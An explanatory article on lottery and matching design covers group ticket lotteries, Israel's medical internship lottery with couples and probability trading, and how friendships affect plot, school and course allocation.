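Groups seem to enter more than once. The Big Sur Marathon in California has a group lottery and asks each group to enter through a single leader. Arnosti and Bonet found that the 2019 winners included two teams called "Taylor's", with different leaders, as well as "What the Hill?" and "What the Hill?!". The rules of the US diversity visa lottery allow a husband and wife to enter separately, and if either wins, both can get visas.

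A group lottery removes this advantage. Members name each other in advance, and the organiser draws whole groups, giving each a ticket for every member. The lottery ends when the organiser draws a group that is too large for the tickets left. New York uses this method for affordable housing. Arnosti and Bonet proved that naming the true group is the only strategy that is always best. But the organiser has to collect everyone's names and check them when people claim their tickets, which is a lot of work when the prize is only a cheap theatre ticket.

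Arnosti and Bonet therefore propose a weighted individual lottery, in which people still enter only the number of tickets they want. At each draw, a person's chance of being drawn next is inversely proportional to that number, so someone who requests four tickets is a quarter as likely to be drawn as someone who requests one. Four friends who each request four tickets have the same combined chance as one person who requests a single ticket. More than one of the friends can still win, but this happens less often than it would without the weights.

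| Method | Chance for each friend | Chance for each person going alone | Tickets wasted on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual lottery, all four friends enter | 93% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Weighted individual lottery, all four friends enter | 56% | 61% | 0.9 |
| Group lottery | 56% | 64% | 0.7 |

A ticket counts as wasted if nobody takes it, or if it goes to a group that has too few tickets or already has enough. The group lottery wastes tickets when five, six or seven of the people going alone are drawn before the friends, leaving too few tickets for the friends.

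### Equal chances per person or per group

In an individual lottery, every name has the same chance of being drawn, but someone in a group of four friends can also get in if any of the other three names is drawn. Each friend therefore has a better chance of getting in than a person applying alone. A group lottery gives the four friends one entry, and they get four tickets if they win. Sharing an entry doesn't put them at a disadvantage if the group has the same chance of winning as a person applying alone, because each member can then expect the same number of tickets as that person.

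Arnosti and Bonet call a lottery fair if everyone has the same chance of success. Members of a group succeed or fail together, so this also gives every group the same chance. Equal chances per person and equal chances per group differ only if we count each person's own chance of being drawn and ignore that the rest of their group benefits too.

The definition also ignores tickets that a group can't use. Suppose a person going alone has a 1% chance of getting one ticket, and a couple has a 1% chance of getting two tickets and otherwise gets one. Their chances of success are equal, but the person going alone would gladly swap with the couple to be sure of a ticket.

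In the example with twelve people, the organiser can give everyone exactly a two-thirds chance without wasting any tickets. With a probability of two-thirds, the organiser gives tickets to the friends and to four of the others, picked at random. Otherwise, all eight of the others get tickets. Arnosti and Bonet proved that there is always a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance and wastes at most *s* − 1 tickets on average, where *s* is the size of the largest group.

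They still recommend the ordinary group lottery in most cases. An organiser can run it with names on slips of paper while the applicants watch, and unclaimed tickets can go to the next group in the order. A lottery over complete outcomes has no next group, and calculating the outcomes may be impractical in a large market.

*Fair and Truthful Giveaway Lotteries* proves that a lottery can't always make the lowest chance among groups as high as possible, then the next lowest, while also meeting a strong requirement that people never gain by misreporting their groups.

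### Guarantees and real lotteries

Let *k* be the number of tickets, *n* the number of people and *s* the size of the largest group. Arnosti and Bonet's guarantees depend on two ratios, κ = (*s* − 1)/*k* and α = *k*/*n*, and on the function *g*(α) = (1 − *e*^(−α))/α, which is close to 1 when tickets are scarce.

| Method | Minimum share of tickets put to use | Lowest chance as a share of the highest, at least |
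| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual lottery | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Individual lottery with a limit of ℓ tickets, if no group is larger | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ |
| Weighted individual lottery | (1 − κ)*g*(α) | (1 − 2κ)*g*(α) |
| Group lottery | 1 − κ | 1 − 2κ |
| Lottery with exactly equal chances | 1 − κ | 1 |

The proof for the individual lottery uses one very large group. Suppose 10,000 people enter for 5,000 tickets, and 1,000 of them belong to a club whose members each request 1,000 tickets. About one in ten names drawn belongs to a club member, and five such names use up the tickets. The whole club is almost certain to get in, but only about 45 of the other 9,000 people do. Nearly 4,000 tickets go to club members who don't need them.

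A group lottery is unfair only because the last few tickets may be enough for a small group but not a large one. With 21 tickets, 1,000 couples and one person going alone, each couple has a 1% chance of getting tickets and the person alone has a 1.1% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.91, almost as low as the guarantee allows.

Arnosti and Bonet's version ends the lottery when it reaches a group that doesn't fit, even if a ticket remains. If the organiser instead skipped that group and offered the last ticket to someone who could use it, the person going alone in this market would be certain to get a ticket, while each couple's chance would stay at 1%.

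In 2016, about 10,000 people a day applied for 21 discounted tickets to the musical *Hamilton*, with a limit of two each. A group lottery would use at least 95% of the tickets, and nobody's chance would be less than 90% of anyone else's. A weighted lottery would do almost as well. In an individual lottery with so few tickets, two partners would rarely both win, but they would roughly double their chance of getting tickets by both entering.

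The Big Sur Marathon's 2020 lottery had 702 places and groups of up to 15. In this case, the guarantees are 98% and 96% for a group lottery, and 76% and 74% for a weighted lottery. The weighted lottery's guarantees are lower because Arnosti and Bonet cautiously assume that every member of every group entered.

The guarantees for the weighted lottery also assume that people request exactly as many tickets as their group needs. This is the best strategy for groups of up to three, but a larger group can sometimes gain by requesting fewer. If 17 people apply for 16 tickets and four of them are friends, the friends do better by requesting two each, provided that the others request exactly what they need. Each friend is then more likely to be drawn, although two of them must now be drawn for all four to get tickets. This helps only because almost everyone gets a ticket anyway. Arnosti and Bonet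 conjecture that requesting fewer tickets never helps when the group's chance of success is below about 63%, and have proved this for a broad class of strategies.

The model assumes that spare tickets are worthless. One guide to the *Hamilton* lottery advised people always to request two. If someone who would have gone alone wins and takes a friend, the model counts the second ticket as wasted, even though the friend may value it.

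### Israel's internship lottery

Unlike identical tickets, hospitals differ from one another, so a lottery for hospital places also has to take preferences into account. In Israel, medical graduates work as interns for a year before they are licensed. Hospitals don't choose their interns, because the government wants to spread able ones across the country. In *Redesigning the Israeli Medical Internship Match*, Alon, Bronfman and colleagues (2015) describe the lottery that placed interns until 2014 and the one they designed to replace it.

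Under the old rules, students ranked the hospitals, which numbered 23 in the years before the change. They then took turns in a random order, and each got the highest-ranked hospital on their list that still had a place.

Any two students could register as a couple. About 10% of interns did so, and most of these couples were friends who wanted to share a flat if they were sent somewhere they knew nobody. A couple took one joint turn. If a hospital had only one place left, they moved on to the next hospital on their list. They couldn't rank pairs of different hospitals, but the rules guaranteed that they would be kept together.

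Under the Israeli rule, a couple's joint turn is as likely to come early as a single student's, so each partner has about the same chance of a popular hospital as anyone else. Chile's family lottery numbers have a similar effect for siblings. In the British Foundation Programme, linked pairs are at a disadvantage because they have to wait for the lower-ranked partner's turn.

Israeli students were less generous to parents than to couples. Each year they voted on whether to guarantee students with children a place in their home district, and in 2014 and 2015 they rejected any such benefit. A joint turn doesn't move a couple up the queue, but guaranteeing a parent a district can deprive someone with an earlier turn of a place there.

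### Trading probabilities

Under the old lottery, students would have been happy to trade some of their chances of getting particular hospitals. Bronfman, Hassidim and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Assigning Israeli medical graduates to internships* with four hospitals, A to D, that have one place each. Alice and Diane rank them A, B, C, D, while Bob and Charlie rank them A, B, D, C.

Each student has a ¼ chance of A and a ¼ chance of B. Alice gets C if she goes third, or if she goes fourth and Diane did not go third, so her chance of C is ¼ + ¼ × ⅔ = 5/12. That leaves a 1/12 chance of D, her last choice. Bob has a 5/12 chance of D and a 1/12 chance of C, his last choice. If Alice and Bob swap these 1/12 chances, each has a ½ chance of their third choice and no chance of their last. Charlie and Diane can do the same.

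Other trades require a measure of how much students value each choice. The designers used surveys to settle on (*m* − *i* + 1)² points for an *i*th choice among *m* hospitals. With 23 hospitals, a first choice is worth 529 points, a second 484, a ninth 225 and a tenth 196.

Suppose now that Alice and Bob have the same first choice and the same tenth choice, but Bob's second choice is Alice's ninth. Alice can give Bob a 10% chance of that hospital for a 5% chance of their first choice and a 5% chance of their tenth. She gives up 22.5 points and gains 36.25, while Bob gives up 36.25 and gains 48.4.

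A computer makes all such trades at once. It simulates the old lottery many times to estimate each student's chances, then finds the table of probabilities that gives students the most points in total without exceeding any hospital's capacity or leaving any student with fewer points than under the old lottery. The points may describe some students' preferences badly. Bronfman and colleagues give the example of a student who likes their top eight hospitals equally and hates the rest.

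The new method also gives up strategy-proofness. The designers believed students were still ranking hospitals truthfully, and expected tips for gaming the lottery to appear on social media if that changed. Students had already used social media to arrange illegal sales of internships, at about $2,500 for a good one. Roth and Shorrer (2015), in *The redesign of the medical intern assignment mechanism in Israel*, welcomed the change but called for continued monitoring for abuse.

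### Tables that no lottery can produce

Once the computer has a table of probabilities, an assignment still has to be drawn from it. Drawing a hospital separately for each student could send too many students to the same one. If all students are single, a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees a list of complete assignments, none of which overfills a hospital, with weights such that picking one by weight gives every student exactly the chances in the table.

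This can fail for couples, even if both partners have the same chances. Suppose North and Lake have four places each.

| | Chance of North | Chance of Lake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three single students | 1 | 0 |
| Three other single students | 0 | 1 |
| Dana and Eli, who must stay together | ½ | ½ |

On average, each hospital gets three single students and one member of the couple, which fills its four places. But Dana and Eli must go to the same hospital. If they go to North, it has five interns for four places, so one of the single students who was certain of North has to go to Lake. No lottery can therefore match the probabilities in the table. The closest one chooses at random which student moves, so each single student has a 5/6 chance of getting the hospital they were supposed to be certain of.

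Alon and colleagues proved that when couples take part, it is NP-hard to decide whether any lottery can produce a given table. They designed an algorithm that comes close to the table instead. It first draws up a weighted list of placements for the couples alone, treating each couple as one student and rounding capacities up where necessary. For each of these placements, it reduces the single students' chances at any hospital where couples took more than their expected share. It then assigns the single students and moves anyone left over to a vacant place.

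Couples therefore get exactly the chances in the table, and only single students' chances differ from it. The condition that nobody should be worse off than under the old lottery applies to the table before this correction, so it doesn't fully protect single students.

Alon and colleagues measure the error by adding up the sizes of the changes in a student's chances across all hospitals. In the example, each single student loses 1/6 at one hospital and gains 1/6 at the other, so the total is 1/3. If the smallest hospital has *q* places, the total is at most 2/*q*, as long as single students are expected to fill at least half of the places at every hospital. No algorithm can guarantee less than 2/(*q* + 2), which is 1/3 when *q* is 4.

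Israel's smallest hospital took four interns, so the guarantee only limited the error there to ½. In simulations with 496 interns, including 24 couples, and preference lists based on real ones, the error averaged about 0.15 for the most affected intern in each market and less than 0.02 across all interns. The largest errors occurred when couples had a chance of going to the smallest hospital.

### Adoption and results

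The class of 2012 rejected the new method because students feared bugs and backdoors in the software. For 2014, the designers offered students the full list of assignments and weights, so that they could check their own chances and draw the assignment themselves. In the vote that followed, 80% of voters, or 55% of all students, were in favour.

Bronfman and colleagues compared the 2014 results with what the old lottery would have done.

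| Hospital received | Old lottery | New lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 203 | 216 |
| Second choice | 50 | 84 |
| Third choice | 59 | 70 |

The average position of students' assigned hospitals on their lists improved from 4.594 to 3.686. For graduates of foreign medical schools, who have a separate lottery, it improved from 2.549 to 2.042. These averages assume that the lists were truthful, and they combine single students with couples, so they don't show how much couples gained.

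Students voted in January 2015 to keep the new method for another year. The lottery has grown since then, and 704 graduates of Israeli schools took part in January 2022, according to *Attracting medical school graduates to residency programs in remotely located hospitals*. The Ministry of Health still places interns by lottery, according to Burger, Belinsky and colleagues (2026) in *From licensure to residency*. Hadar (2026) reports in *Israel’s most wanted hospital for interns revealed* that 422 graduates of foreign schools were allocated under a new reform. The continued use of a lottery doesn't show that it still trades probabilities as it did in 2014, or that couples still have the same guarantee.

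## Friendship networks and preferences over other people's placements

A group lottery works because each person belongs to exactly one group. When friendships overlap, there is no obvious group to draw, so a clearinghouse has to take account of each person's friends individually. The simplest way is the formula from the village example, in which buyers choose building plots and care who lives next door. If *A*(*i*) is the plot that buyer *i* gets under allocation *A*, the buyer's utility is

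*Uᵢ*(*A*) = *uᵢ*(*A*(*i*)) + Σ φ*ᵢⱼ*.

*uᵢ* is the value of the plot, between 0 and 1, and the sum covers only friends *j* whose plots adjoin *i*'s. Ben's sum can include Amy and Cara, while Amy's includes people Ben has never met.

### Three buyers and three plots

In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two of three buyers are friends. We will call them Nell and Finn and assume each values living next door to the other at 0.5. The third buyer, Greta, has no friends in the village. The Mill and Bridge plots are next to each other, and Hilltop is next to neither.

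| | Hilltop | Mill | Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nell | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Greta | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Nell chooses first, then Finn, then Greta. If Nell takes Mill, Finn would choose Hilltop, which is worth 1 to him, over joining her at Bridge, which is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Nell foresees this and takes Hilltop herself.

| | Nell | Finn | Greta | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
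| Each makes their own best choice | Hilltop, 1 | Bridge, 0.4 | Mill, 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Nell and Finn live next door | Mill, 1.4 | Bridge, 0.9 | Hilltop, 1 | 3.3 |

All three would be better off in the second row, but Nell can't bring it about alone.

Finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard even if the planner knows everyone's values, each buyer likes all the plots equally, and every friendship is worth the same. Suppose each buyer has two friends and the friendships form a single ring. To make all friends neighbours, the planner would need to find a route that moves only between neighbouring plots, visits every plot once and returns to its start. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

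Elkind and colleagues therefore assume that each buyer has at most one friend. They argue that the ties that matter when people buy land are mostly between siblings or households with a long connection. This assumption removes the overlap, so their guarantees don't cover someone like Ben, who has two friends.

Even with this assumption, finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard, but a planner can quickly find one worth at least half as much by working out two allocations and choosing the better. The first puts as many pairs of friends as possible on adjoining plots, starting with the pairs who value it most. The second ignores friendships and maximises the total value of the plots. The highest possible total is a friendship part plus a plot part, and neither part can exceed the total of the corresponding allocation, so the better allocation is worth at least half of that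 sum.

### Choosing plots in turn

The planner doesn't know these values, so Elkind and colleagues looked for a simple procedure in which buyers choose for themselves. They started from random serial dictatorship, in which people choose one at a time in a random order, as in Israel's old internship lottery. If there were no friendships, each buyer would just take the best plot left, but friendships mean that buyers have to predict what others will choose later.

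In one example with four plots in a row, the first buyer does best to choose the plot next to his favourite. If he took his favourite, his friend, who chooses last, would be left with the plot at the far end. The two become neighbours, but each would prefer the other's plot.

In a "choose-together" version, a buyer picks a plot and may name a friend, who chooses next but can't name anyone else. The example of Nell and Finn shows that this can still give a poor result. This version also rewards lying. If Nell takes Mill and names Greta as her friend, Greta takes Hilltop, Finn has to take Bridge, and Nell's utility rises from 1 to 1.4.

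A "choose-adjacent" version requires the named friend to take an adjoining plot if one is free. Nell can now take Mill and name Finn, who has to take Bridge. Elkind and colleagues proved that nobody can gain by misreporting a friendship under this rule. A buyer's best possible outcome is either the best plot with a free neighbouring plot and her friend beside her, or the best plot on its own, and she can get whichever she prefers by being truthful. The allocation is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

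The friend can lose out because he no longer chooses his own plot. Suppose only two plots adjoin, everyone values one of them at 0 and every other plot at 1, and being next to a friend is worth 0.1. The first buyer takes the better of the adjoining plots and names her friend, who has to take the worthless one. She gains 0.1, but he gets only 0.1 instead of the plot worth 1 he would probably have got otherwise.

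If friends can decline invitations, buyers can again gain by lying about who their friends are. Suppose four plots are in a row and Nell, who wants to live beside Finn, takes the second. Finn wants the fourth and would decline her invitation. Nell can instead invite a stranger, who takes the first plot. Another buyer who wanted that plot now wants the fourth, and if he chooses before Finn, Finn has to take the third. The false invitation raises the chance that Finn ends up next to Nell from one in six to one in two.

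If living next to a friend is worth more than any plot, the choose-together rule is also truthful and Pareto optimal, because friends always take adjoining plots if they can.

### How the guarantee depends on the value of friendship

Elkind and colleagues also worked out what share of the best possible total each rule guarantees on average. These results assume that buyers value each plot at either 0 or 1 and that every friendship has the same value, φ. The choose-adjacent rule is changed so that friendless buyers who like none of the remaining plots wait until the end. If φ is above 1, this version guarantees at least 1/(2φ + 2) of the best total on average.

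This guarantee gets worse as friendships become more valuable. Suppose a village has 100 buyers, with only one pair of friends and one pair of adjoining plots. Everyone values one of the adjoining plots at 1 and all other plots at 0, and φ is 100. If a buyer other than the two friends chooses first, that buyer takes the plot everyone wants, and the friends can't be neighbours. There is only a 2% chance that one of the friends chooses first, so the average total is 5, while the best possible total is 201.

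A "friends-first" rule lets pairs of friends choose before everyone else. It guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible total for any φ above 1, but only if people report their friendships honestly. Two strangers could name each other to get an earlier turn.

| Value of a friend next door | Choose-adjacent guarantees | Friends-first guarantees, with honest reports | Limit for any rule that is truthful about plots |
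| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 95% |

The limit in the last column is 2φ/(2φ + 1). To see where it comes from, suppose one central plot adjoins all the others, which don't adjoin each other. Every buyer has one friend and values every plot at 0. Whoever gets the central plot has their friend next door, so the total is 2φ. In a large village, some buyer has almost no chance of getting the central plot.

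Now suppose that buyer comes to value the central plot at 1. If the rule then gave her a better chance of getting it, she could gain by claiming to value it when she only wanted to live beside her friend. A truthful rule therefore has to keep her chance close to zero, so the total stays near 2φ when it could have been 2φ + 1.

Weak friendships can therefore reduce the share of the best total that a truthful rule can guarantee. When nobody has friends, that share is about 69% for buyers with the same kind of plot values. All these figures are worst cases, and the gap between the choose-adjacent guarantee and the limit is wide, so better rules may exist.

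### Predicting how others will react

Buyers in the village have no priority for particular plots. In schools and hospitals, where applicants do have priorities, a clearinghouse must also consider who might block a matching.

Suppose Elm School and Oak School each have two free places. Walt wants to be at the same school as Vera, but Vera wants to be at a different school from him. Vera wants to move whenever they are together, and Walt wants to move whenever they are apart, so no matching is stable if each considers only the immediate effect of moving. But if Vera expects Walt to follow her, she has no reason to move.

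In 1996, Sasaki and Toda proposed a definition of stability that includes a pair's predictions about how others would react if the two matched with each other. The pair blocks a matching only if both would gain under every reaction they think possible. Sasaki and Toda proved that this definition guarantees a stable matching in every market only if pairs treat all reactions as possible. That requires extreme caution, since a pupil would have to turn down a much better school if there were any way her friends could end up scattered.

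Deferred acceptance also becomes unreliable. *Two-Sided Matching with Externalities* (Bando, Kawasaki and Muto, 2016) explains that the algorithm depends on nobody regretting a rejection. An employer that cares whom its rivals hire may reject an applicant and later want her back because a rival has hired someone else.

Bando and colleagues also caution that results about couples don't carry over directly to models with externalities. Those results treat a couple as one decision-maker, but Walt and Vera decide separately and either can leave the other.

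### Pupils who put their own school first

Predictions about how others will react don't matter if pupils care about their own school first, and about other people's placements only when their own school stays the same. A pupil who moves to a better school then gains whatever others do. Duque and Torres-Martínez (2023) point out in *The Strong Effects of Weak Externalities on School Choice* that such a market has the same stable matchings as one in which pupils care only about their own school.

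But they proved that even this mild concern for others can make it impossible for a mechanism to be both stable and strategy-proof. The first example, with Amy, Ben and Cara, shows why. If everyone is truthful, the only stable matching puts Amy at North, Cara at Lake and Ben at Hill, but Amy and Cara both want to swap. If Ben lists only Hill, the matching after the swap also becomes stable, so a mechanism has to choose between the two.

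Whichever matching the mechanism chooses, someone can gain by misreporting. If it chooses the swap, Ben gains from his false list whenever he is glad to see Amy do well. If it doesn't, Amy can gain when Ben really does want only Hill, because listing only Lake makes the matching after the swap the only stable one.

This conflict disappears if priorities never let a pupil block a swap between two others when his own place would be the same either way. This holds, for example, when all schools rank pupils in the same order. A district could also use top trading cycles, which remains strategy-proof for these pupils but does not guarantee stability.

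Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez (2024), in *Local Non-Bossiness*, found a solution with fewer drawbacks when pupils care first about their own school and then only about who else goes there. They proved that, under deferred acceptance, a pupil can't change her schoolmates without changing her own school. Ben's false list changes who goes to North and Lake, but not who goes to Hill. Pupils with these preferences therefore have no reason to misreport, and deferred acceptance is the only mechanism that is both stable and strategy-proof for them. If even one pupil also cares about placements at other schools, there may be no such mechanism.

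The district doesn't need to ask these pupils about their friends, but deferred acceptance does nothing to place friends together. The theorem doesn't apply to a child who would accept a slightly worse school to be with a friend.

### Neighbours who want the same school

Neighbours may want their children to attend the same school so that the children can travel together. Dur and Wiseman (2019), in *School choice with neighbors*, show that a stable matching may not exist when pupils have such preferences. Deferred acceptance with pupils proposing is then neither stable nor strategy-proof. Dur and Wiseman propose a modified version in which schools make the offers.

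Some evidence suggests that neighbours influence each other's school choices. Matta and Orellana (2026), in *Neighbors' Spillovers on High School Choice*, used Chile's school lotteries to separate the effect of a neighbour's school from other reasons why neighbours choose alike. Pupils were 9–12% more likely to put a high school first, and to attend it, if their closest neighbour had gone there the year before. The effect was larger in areas with better access to parks and recreation centres, where neighbours may meet more often. But pupils might have learned about the school from the neighbour without particularly wanting to go there together, so the effect doesn't measure how much pupils value a friend's company.

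San Francisco's assignment system can send close neighbours to schools at opposite ends of the city. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) reports that some parents thought this harmed their children's education, and that one parent stressed the importance of building relationships within the community.

### Companions who agree with each other

A stable matching also always exists if people agree enough about whom they want to be with. Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, studied markets in which people care about everyone in their own group, including the school or employer, but not about other groups. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two members of a group rank all the groups that include both of them in the same order. Pycia proved that when preferences can vary widely with circumstances, a stable matching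 exists in all circumstances if and only if preferences are always pairwise aligned.

Partnerships that share profits equally meet this condition, because all the partners prefer whichever partnership has the highest profit per head. Pycia's 2010 draft explains why the result is stable. Nobody in the partnership with the highest profit per head can do better elsewhere, so it stays together. The same is then true of the best partnership among the remaining people, and so on.

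Vera and Walt's market does not meet the condition, because Elm would rather fill both places than have Vera alone, but Vera would rather be there without Walt. Overlapping friendships can also violate it, even when everyone likes each other. Suppose Ben and Amy have two of a school's three places. Ben wants his friend Cara to get the third, and Amy wants her friend Zoe to get it.

When preferences aren't aligned, a clearinghouse can search for a stable matching. In 2007, Echenique and Yenmez published an algorithm that allows any preferences over colleagues. According to Duque-Rosas and colleagues, it produces a set of matchings that contains every stable one, if any exist.

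The larger obstacle is collecting the preferences. If 21 pupils apply to a school with five places, each pupil could have any of 4,845 sets of four classmates. Few parents could rank them all, even for one school.

### Courses with friends

Allocating university courses is more complicated because students take several and can share some with one friend and some with another. In *Distributed course allocation with asymmetric friendships*, Khakhiashvili, Dery and Grinshpoun (2023) add up the values a student gives to their courses, then add a bonus for every course shared with a friend.

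In one study, second-year engineering students at Ariel University in Israel were asked to rank nine elective courses and name, in order, three people they would like to study with. Of the 184 who took part, 177 gave complete answers. Each student was to get three courses. In the main calculations, a first-choice course was worth nine points and a last choice one point. Sharing a course with the first, second or third friend added six, four or two points.

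The algorithm starts by giving each student three random courses. In each of 50 rounds, many students switch to the best available combination, given their friends' current courses. If a course is too full, the algorithm removes students at random. For instance, if 80 students have a course with 60 seats, each has a one-in-four chance of having to choose again.

The researchers compared this with a draft in which students take turns to choose one course at a time, reversing the order after each round. Students could consider only the friends who had already chosen. With more than 65 seats per course, the new algorithm achieved a slightly higher total. The draft did slightly better with 60 seats per course, when there were 540 seats for the 531 that students needed. But students at the end of the draft order did much worse than those at the start, whereas the new algorithm treated them about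 equally.

These totals depend on the point values the researchers chose. A student gets 24 points for being placed in their three favourite courses, and another 36 for sharing all of them with all three friends. The students ranked courses and friends, but they didn't say how much they would give up to be with a friend.

### What a clearinghouse could ask

The village formula needs a number for each friendship, on the same scale as the value of a plot. People may find that number hard to estimate, and a clearinghouse can't check their answers. *The Dichotomous Affiliate Stable Matching Problem* (Knittel, Dooley and Dickerson, 2022) uses only yes-or-no answers in its model of universities that care where their own graduates find jobs. Each university says whether it approves of each applicant, and of each possible employer for each of its graduates. Its utility is the number of approved applicants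 it gets, plus λ times the number of approved jobs its graduates get.

Knittel and colleagues proved that a stable matching always exists in this model, even when blocking coalitions anticipate how the people they leave behind will rematch. The result is about employers and their former students, so it doesn't show that the same would work for friends. But a yes-or-no question about each friend would be much easier to answer than a request for a numerical weight.

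The Ariel survey suggests that people can also list a few names. Such a list is sensitive because it can reveal who is popular and whose friendship is not returned. Khakhiashvili and colleagues therefore designed their algorithm so that students don't have to give all their preferences to a central office. They did not settle whether students would answer truthfully, and left that question to later research.

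A clearinghouse could count only friendships that both people report, but this wouldn't stop strangers from naming each other. The choose-adjacent rule discourages false reports by making the named friend take an adjoining plot. If a school match used this rule, a child who named a friend might have to accept a school she didn't want.

Concern for others can make people more truthful. In *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026), an organiser wants to give a single good to whoever values it most, without payments. Everyone benefits when the recipient values it highly. The network shows only who knows whose valuation, not who cares about whom.

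Suppose Nell values the good at 0.9 and Finn values it at 0.6. When one of them gets it, the other benefits by half the recipient's valuation. If both claim to value it most, the organiser gives each a third of it and destroys the rest.

| | Claims it when the other does too | Lets the other have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nell | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Finn | 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.45 |

Nell does better by claiming the good, and Finn does better by letting her have it. Makihara proved that an organiser can ensure the right person gets the good, whatever people believe about each other, if and only if at least two people know everyone's valuation. If the good is a single place, destroying a third of it means leaving it empty with probability one-third, which a school or hospital would find hard to justify.

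Makihara also describes a 2025 model by Bloch and colleagues in which the network does show who cares about whom, and everyone except the organiser knows who deserves the good. Bloch and colleagues identify when a strategy-proof mechanism can give the good to that person. In a school match, few families know enough about other applicants for either approach to work.

### People with few friends

A clearinghouse that maximises total utility will favour popular people. Suppose a newcomer with no friends values a plot at 1. Another buyer values the plot itself at 0 but has a friend on each of the three neighbouring plots, and living next to each other is worth 0.3 to each friend in a pair. Giving this buyer the plot adds 0.9 to their own utility and 0.9 to their friends', for a total of 1.8. Giving it to the newcomer adds only 1, so the clearinghouse gives it to the buyer with friends.

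Researchers have limited this advantage in two ways. Khakhiashvili and colleagues gave every student three friends so that nobody would gain from having more. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities*, Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin (2018) make the weights that each person puts on their own and other people's items add up to one. Someone who puts 0.8 on their own items has 0.2 left to divide among their friends, however many there are. Neither limit helps a child who has just moved to a city and has no friends to name.

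The case for honouring friendships is that they affect people's welfare as much as many things clearinghouses already count. Khakhiashvili and colleagues also cite research linking being in class with friends to better academic performance. But friends have a weaker claim to priority than siblings, because separating siblings can give parents a second journey every morning, and because a district can check who is related but not who is friends.

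Keeping neighbours together could also limit other children's opportunities. Some San Francisco parents want a return to neighbourhood schools, but *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* warns that this would restrict access for the many families who use the current system to leave their local school. Pupils with priority under the current system went to schools where an average of 45% of pupils met the expected standard in tests, compared with 31.6% at their neighbourhood schools.

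Placing friends together need not make anyone else worse off. When Nell and Finn live next door to each other, Greta gets her favourite plot. A clearinghouse could first work out the placements without considering friendships, then change them only if nobody would be worse off. Nobody would then lose a place for having fewer friends than someone else. But people might still try to gain by naming false friends, and fewer friends would end up together than if the clearinghouse maximised total utility.
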